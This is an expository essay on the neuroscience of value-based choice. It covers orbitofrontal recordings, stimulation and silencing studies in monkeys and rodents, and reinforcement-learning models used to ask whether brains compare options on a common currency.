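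Chosen-value cells look most like a common currency, since the same cells respond to either juice. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, these cells should respond about equally to both. But there is no chosen value until the monkey has chosen, so this signal comes too late to be the basis of the choice. Offer-value cells could be the basis if the grape cells and the apple cells encode value in the same unit.

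The evidence is mixed on whether neurons signal value in a fixed unit. In an experiment published by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz in 1999, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. One explanation is that neurons have a maximum firing rate and adjust their responses to the range of values on offer. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the cells signal a preference, which is the result of a comparison and not an input to it. Other experiments found responses that changed less with the alternatives, though Hayden and Niv say that in most of them the responses still depended on the alternatives to some extent.

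Experimenters can separate the inputs from the result by showing the options one at a time. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found that many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two options when the second appeared. Absolute and relative value signals may also coexist. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued snack foods. Activity at many sites rose with the value of the current snack, while other orbitofrontal sites also responded to the value of earlier ones.

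### The same regions for food, money and faces

Comparing two juices is a narrow test of a scale that is supposed to cover everything. Brain imaging studies in people have used a much wider range of goods. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe the usual design. People in a scanner look at various items and either choose between them or say how much they like each one. Researchers use these answers to estimate each item's value to that person, then look for brain regions where activity rises with the estimate.

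The regions that appear most often are the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, next to the orbitofrontal cortex. According to Sripada, these regions respond to food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods and social gains. Brosch and Sander add to this list charitable donations and, from a study of moral dilemmas, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued from results like these that the brain has a neural common currency. The strongest support is that activity in these regions can predict how much of one good someone will trade for another. If a person's value regions respond equally to a sandwich and to four dollars, that person should be roughly indifferent between them. Brain activity does predict which of two items people choose, at least when the items differ considerably in value.

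This is better evidence than overlap alone. Imaging measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons. If one set of cells in a block responded to food and another to money, the scan would show a single active region. Accurate exchange rates are harder to explain this way, because the two sets would have to respond in proportion to each other. But that proportion could also appear if both sets controlled something that increases with value, such as attention.

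### Why correlation doesn't show comparison

Hayden and Niv argue that this problem affects nearly all the evidence. An animal that expects a large reward is more attentive and aroused, and moves more vigorously. All of these increase with value, so a neuron that controlled any of them would look like a value neuron. Researchers usually estimate value from choices, which makes the problem worse, because anything that influences choices will then correlate with the estimate.

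Neurons might also encode what an option is instead of what it is worth. Suppose an experiment uses three rewards, and a neuron responds to each with a different strength that is unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders of those strengths, one rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value by chance. With four rewards, the proportion is 2 in 24, or a twelfth. Orbitofrontal recordings do contain cells whose responses rise or fall with value, although most cells show no relation to it.

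In a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, monkeys saw pictures that promised 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer program could identify from orbitofrontal activity, better than chance, which of the four amounts was on offer. Hayden and Niv reply that the program might have distinguished four different outcomes without the activity placing them on any scale.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test: show a monkey two pictures together that each signal a reward of 0.05 millilitres. If the neurons encode value, their response should resemble the response to a single picture that signals 0.10 millilitres. The monkey must not have seen the pair before, or it could have learned the pair as a separate outcome. This resembles Shizgal and Conover's test with bundles of sugar and brain stimulation, but it tests for addition in the neurons themselves. Hayden and Niv knew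 of no one who had run the test.

In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As a monkey consumed both, it tired of one faster than the other, and its choices and orbitofrontal responses changed accordingly. A fixed code for each bundle's identity couldn't explain this, since the responses changed while the bundles stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show that the neurons would combine the values of the two rewards in a bundle the monkey had never encountered.

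Even if the activity of certain neurons correlated perfectly with a monkey's choices, those neurons might encode either the value that causes the choices or just the monkey's preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To tell which, an experimenter would need a case where value and preference differ, but the only measure of value is preference. Training can make people prefer a snack by drawing their attention to it, without improving the snack, and activity in value regions changes too. Hayden and Niv count this against value coding. A defender could say that the training changed the snack's value to the person, but if every change in preference counts as a change in value, value can't explain preference.

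This argument weakens the evidence from correlations, but experimenters can still test the question by altering a signal and predicting which way choices will move. The argument also leaves open how an animal could choose well without values. Hayden and Niv take their answer from reinforcement learning.

### Learning tendencies instead of values

In policy-gradient learning, an agent adjusts its tendencies to act without storing a value for each action. Suppose an animal can take one of two actions and has a tendency for each, *h₁* and *h₂*. The tendencies set the probability of the first action:

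probability of action 1 = e^*h₁* / (e^*h₁* + e^*h₂*)

If the tendencies are equal, each action has a probability of 0.5. After each choice, the animal changes both tendencies:

- It raises the tendency of the action it took by step size × reward × (1 − that action's probability).
- It lowers the tendency of the other action by step size × reward × that other action's probability.

Suppose both tendencies start at 0, the step size is 0.4, and the animal takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The first tendency rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second falls by 0.2. The probability of the first action becomes e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2), or about 0.60.

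The tendencies are not values, though they may look like them. Only the difference between them affects what the animal does, so tendencies of 100.2 and 99.8 would give the same probabilities as 0.2 and −0.2. If an action were really worth 100 more, it would justify crossing more dangerous ground.

An animal can still find the better action in this way. Suppose the first action always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 3, and both tendencies are back at 0, so the animal takes each action half the time. When it takes the first action, the first tendency rises by 0.2. When it takes the second, the first tendency falls by 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6. On average the first tendency falls by 0.2 per choice, so the animal gradually shifts to the second action without ever storing the 1 or the 3. The gap between the tendencies keeps growing with practice instead of settling at 2, so it partly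 reflects how long the animal has been learning.

This version has no baseline, so any positive reward, even a disappointing one, strengthens the action that led to it. An actor-critic learner adds a baseline. Its "critic" learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and its "actor" adjusts the tendencies according to whether the result was better or worse than expected. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the worst. If the basal ganglia, the proposed central selector, work like this, nobody could read the values of actions from them.

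Hayden and Niv cite two experiments in which people seem to learn like this. In one, by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what each would have paid. Their choices and signals in the basal ganglia suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as a policy learner does, rather than tracking the value of each separately.

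In the other study, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options more often brought a reward, and which of another two more often brought a punishment. Suppose the chances were 75 and 25 per cent in each pair. People later chose between the worse of the rewarding options, worth +0.25 on average, and the better of the punishing ones, worth −0.25. They tended to pick the punishing option. A policy learner could easily do this, because it would have learned to take that option and avoid the other.

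A shifting scale could explain this result, though Hayden and Niv say that value learning can't. The average was +0.5 in the rewarding pair and −0.5 in the punishing pair. Relative to those averages, the rewarding option is worth −0.25 and the punishing one +0.25, which would produce the mistake. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a scale with a fixed zero than against stored values of any kind.

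### Whether a currency for learning is enough

Sripada replies that a policy-gradient learner also uses a common currency, but when it learns rather than when it chooses. In what he calls the learning phase, the agent forms the tendencies that will govern its choices in the decision phase. Reward has to be a single number during learning. If an animal finds water after one action and escapes a predator after another, each result changes the animal's tendencies by an amount that depends on its reward. If water counts as 1 and escape as 3, the animal has an exchange rate between them.

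Hayden and Niv accept much of this. They write that reinforcement-learning models in a sense presuppose a common currency of reward, although the models needn't assume that values are transitive or consistent. So there is less disagreement about learning than the papers' titles suggest.

Sripada goes further and says that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency. Any single learner does, more or less by definition, because the method starts from one reward number. But the claim doesn't hold for a whole agent with several learners, such as Humphrys's robots, in which nothing added the learners' private rewards together.

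Sripada also argues that an optimal policy itself carries information about value, since it picks out the actions with the most expected reward. But the actor's weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 show only that the third action is among the best, not whether it is better than the first by 2 drops or by 200. Sripada's own definition of a common currency requires magnitudes, so a policy like this doesn't meet it.

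He concedes the point in his reply for choices that come from learned tendencies, since he says the agent need not use the currency when it decides. He defends a claim about where the tendencies came from, which is different from the claim that animals compare their options on one scale.

The difference matters when the animal's needs change. Suppose it learned its tendencies on days of mild thirst, and then a drought leaves it desperate for water. If it has only tendencies, it can't give water more weight in a sum. It has to learn again, unless it already has a separate set of tendencies for severe thirst.

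A currency used only during learning falls between the ultimate and proximal kinds. It is more than an observer's description because, unlike the trade-offs behind a bird's clutch size, its trade-offs are made within the animal's lifetime and depend on a signal in the brain. But Spurrett's conditions for a proximal currency require the processes that select actions to use information about value, and a policy learner selects actions using only the tendencies that past rewards have shaped.

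### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys

An experimenter can test whether a value signal contributes to choices by changing the signal. In a 2020 study, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory did this by passing electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between two juices.

The prediction relied on how neurons adjust to the range of values. Suppose the offers of grape juice in a session vary in value from 0 to 10 and the offers of apple juice from 0 to 5, and that each group of cells uses the same range of firing rates to cover the values of its own juice. An extra spike then represents twice as much value in a grape cell as in an apple cell, so a current that adds one spike to each should make grape juice seem better relative to apple juice. Across 96 sessions with two monkeys, the current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the larger range.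 This is strong evidence that the signals affect choice, because a current that merely confused the monkeys should not shift choices towards that juice in particular.

It was less clear where the brain compares the values. The monkeys' choices became more erratic when the laboratory applied a strong current of 125 microamperes during the second of two offers. But Ballesta and colleagues accept that a current that strong might spread to nerve fibres from other regions. In 2022 they repeated the experiment at 5 to 15 microamperes. Each session had about 400 trials, and they stimulated the monkey on half of the trials that offered a real choice. They applied the current during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42.

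Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, and normally chooses four drops of apple over one of grape nine times in ten. Weak current applied to the orbitofrontal cortex during the second offer would leave the point of indifference at about three drops, but the monkey might now choose the four drops only eight times in ten. Current during the first offer had no such effect. The current didn't make the monkeys respond more slowly, make more errors or repeat their last choice more often. Because the monkeys could compare the juices only after seeing both, Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison.

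This reading is reasonable, but the current might instead disturb the values rather than the comparison. Current during the first offer might add noise to that offer's value, and the noise could fade during the pause before the second offer. Current during the second offer comes just as the monkey decides, so any noise in that value has less time to fade. On either reading, the signals matter at the moment of choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that monkeys use only learned tendencies in this task.

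The stimulation experiments don't show that all choices work this way. They tested highly trained monkeys with two juices at a time. The results show that signals for two drinks can compete in a shared unit, but the experiments didn't test a trade-off between getting a drink and avoiding a predator. Padoa-Schioppa went further, telling WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preference, probably including whom to marry.

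### Rats that use value to learn

Results in rodents conflict. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice a similar choice of juices and silenced the lateral orbital area. The mice's preferences between juices changed erratically and their choices became more variable. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no change in rats' choices when they silenced the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and had earlier found none when they silenced the lateral part. The medial silencing was effective, since it disrupted the same rats' performance on another task known to depend on that part.

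Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a task in which rats choose between one pair of ports and learn the value of another pair. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port opens the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent of the time, and the other choice port does the reverse. The rat must then go to whichever outcome port has opened, where it may get water. At any time, one outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these chances swap without warning.

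Rats solve this by planning. They learn the values of the outcome ports and use them to calculate the values of the choice ports. If a rat has learned that the left outcome port is worth 0.8 and the right one 0.2, the choice port that usually opens the left one is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The other choice port is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A signal used for choosing should follow the values of the choice ports, 0.68 and 0.32, while a signal used for learning should follow the values of the outcome ports, 0.8 and 0.2.

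Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters in six rats over 51 sessions. The activity clearly followed the values of the outcome ports but only weakly followed those of the choice ports. They then used light to silence the region briefly in nine other rats, with four more as controls. Their model reproduced the effect on behaviour when they disrupted the values used for learning, but not when they disrupted the values used for choosing.

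In this account, the orbitofrontal cortex supplies an expectation to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. If water counts as 1, a rat that expects 0.8 and gets water has an error of 0.2, while a rat that expects 0.2 has an error of 0.8. Without the expectation, water would be equally surprising at the good and bad ports, and the rat would learn poorly about both.

This undermines the inference that a brain signal that correlates with value must be used for choosing, because these signals correlate with value but seem to be used for learning instead. But it gives little support to the claim that animals choose without values. In Miller and colleagues' model, the rat still calculates a value for each choice port and tends to take the port with the higher one. They didn't find where the brain represents the values used for choosing, only that it probably isn't in the orbitofrontal cortex.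 The task used water as its only reward, so it doesn't test whether different goods share a scale.

### Reconciling the experiments

Padoa-Schioppa has argued that value for choosing and value for learning are unrelated in principle, and that his animals have finished learning by the time he tests them. Miller and colleagues reply that animals often keep learning from trial to trial in well-practised tasks, even when it doesn't help them. The two results could also differ because rats and monkeys have different brains, or because picking a juice is a different problem from planning a route to water.

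In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) reviews evidence that doesn't clearly support either side. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can still learn which objects bring a reward, which is surprising if the region stores the values of options, but they have trouble when their needs change. After eating its fill of its favourite food, a healthy monkey will choose objects that bring a different food, while a monkey with damage to the central part of the region tends to keep choosing those that bring the favourite.

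Elisabeth Murray and colleagues found that this problem depends on both where and when the cortex is silenced. Silencing the rear of the central part disrupted the monkeys' choices only if it happened before they ate their fill, while silencing the front did so only afterwards. The rear therefore seems to update values, and the front to retrieve them for a choice. If this is right, the orbitofrontal cortex serves both learning and choosing, and experiments that treat it as one unit will get different results. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (2022) describes another role at the region's outer edge, where damage stops monkeys from crediting a reward to the choice that earned it.

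Some researchers now think that the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents the state of the task, such as which rule currently applies. On this theory, a monkey needs the region to register that it is full and that the objects now lead to something it doesn't want. Value would be one part of a state's description. Barack notes that there is evidence against this theory too, since monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed normally on a task that required them to track an unseen strategy. He regards the debate as unsettled.

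### Choosing without a separate value stage

The search for one region that compares values may be a mistake. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists several other regions that carry value signals and affect choices when experimenters interfere with them. Stott and Redish report that in both rats and monkeys, value-related signals appear in the ventral striatum before they appear in the frontal cortex. They suggest the brain may have several valuation systems, each belonging to a different way of making decisions. These systems could disagree, which would bring back the problem of choosing which one to follow.

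Hayden and Niv compare the brain to a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 respects, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of them, not very accurately, and then signals how good the site seemed. Sites that gain supporters attract more, until one wins. No bee works out the full value of any site. The scouts still need to signal quality in roughly the same way, or a mediocre site with enthusiastic scouts would win. Their signals are therefore much like salience.

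Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, built a model in which no part is dedicated to computing value. Its four inputs were the size and probability of the reward from each of two gambles. These fed three layers of 20 units each and then two output units, and the network chose the gamble with the higher output. After 3,000 training trials, it chose the better gamble about 85 per cent of the time, which is similar to monkeys' performance.

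More than 80 per cent of the network's units responded to reward size, probability, position and the eventual choice together. None responded to value alone. The units responded differently to options with the same expected value, such as a reward of 0.4 with a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.8 with a probability of 0.2 (both 0.16). The network compared the options gradually across its layers. When Balasubramani and colleagues switched off some of the units, its performance declined gradually, mostly on hard choices.

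An experimenter recording from this network would find value signals throughout it, though no layer first computed values and then compared them. That supports Hayden and Niv's warning about correlations. But the network's final outputs are something like a common currency. Balasubramani and colleagues trained it to reduce the difference between its output for the chosen gamble and the reward that gamble brought. This pushes each output towards the gamble's expected value, which is its average reward. The network then compares the two outputs and chooses the gamble with the higher one.

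The model has no separate value stage, but it still needs a shared scale, though only for selecting one option at the end. It also had only one task and one kind of reward. Balasubramani and colleagues accept that a network with many different tasks might divide its work into more specialised parts. An animal that has to find water, food and shelter among predators has many different tasks.
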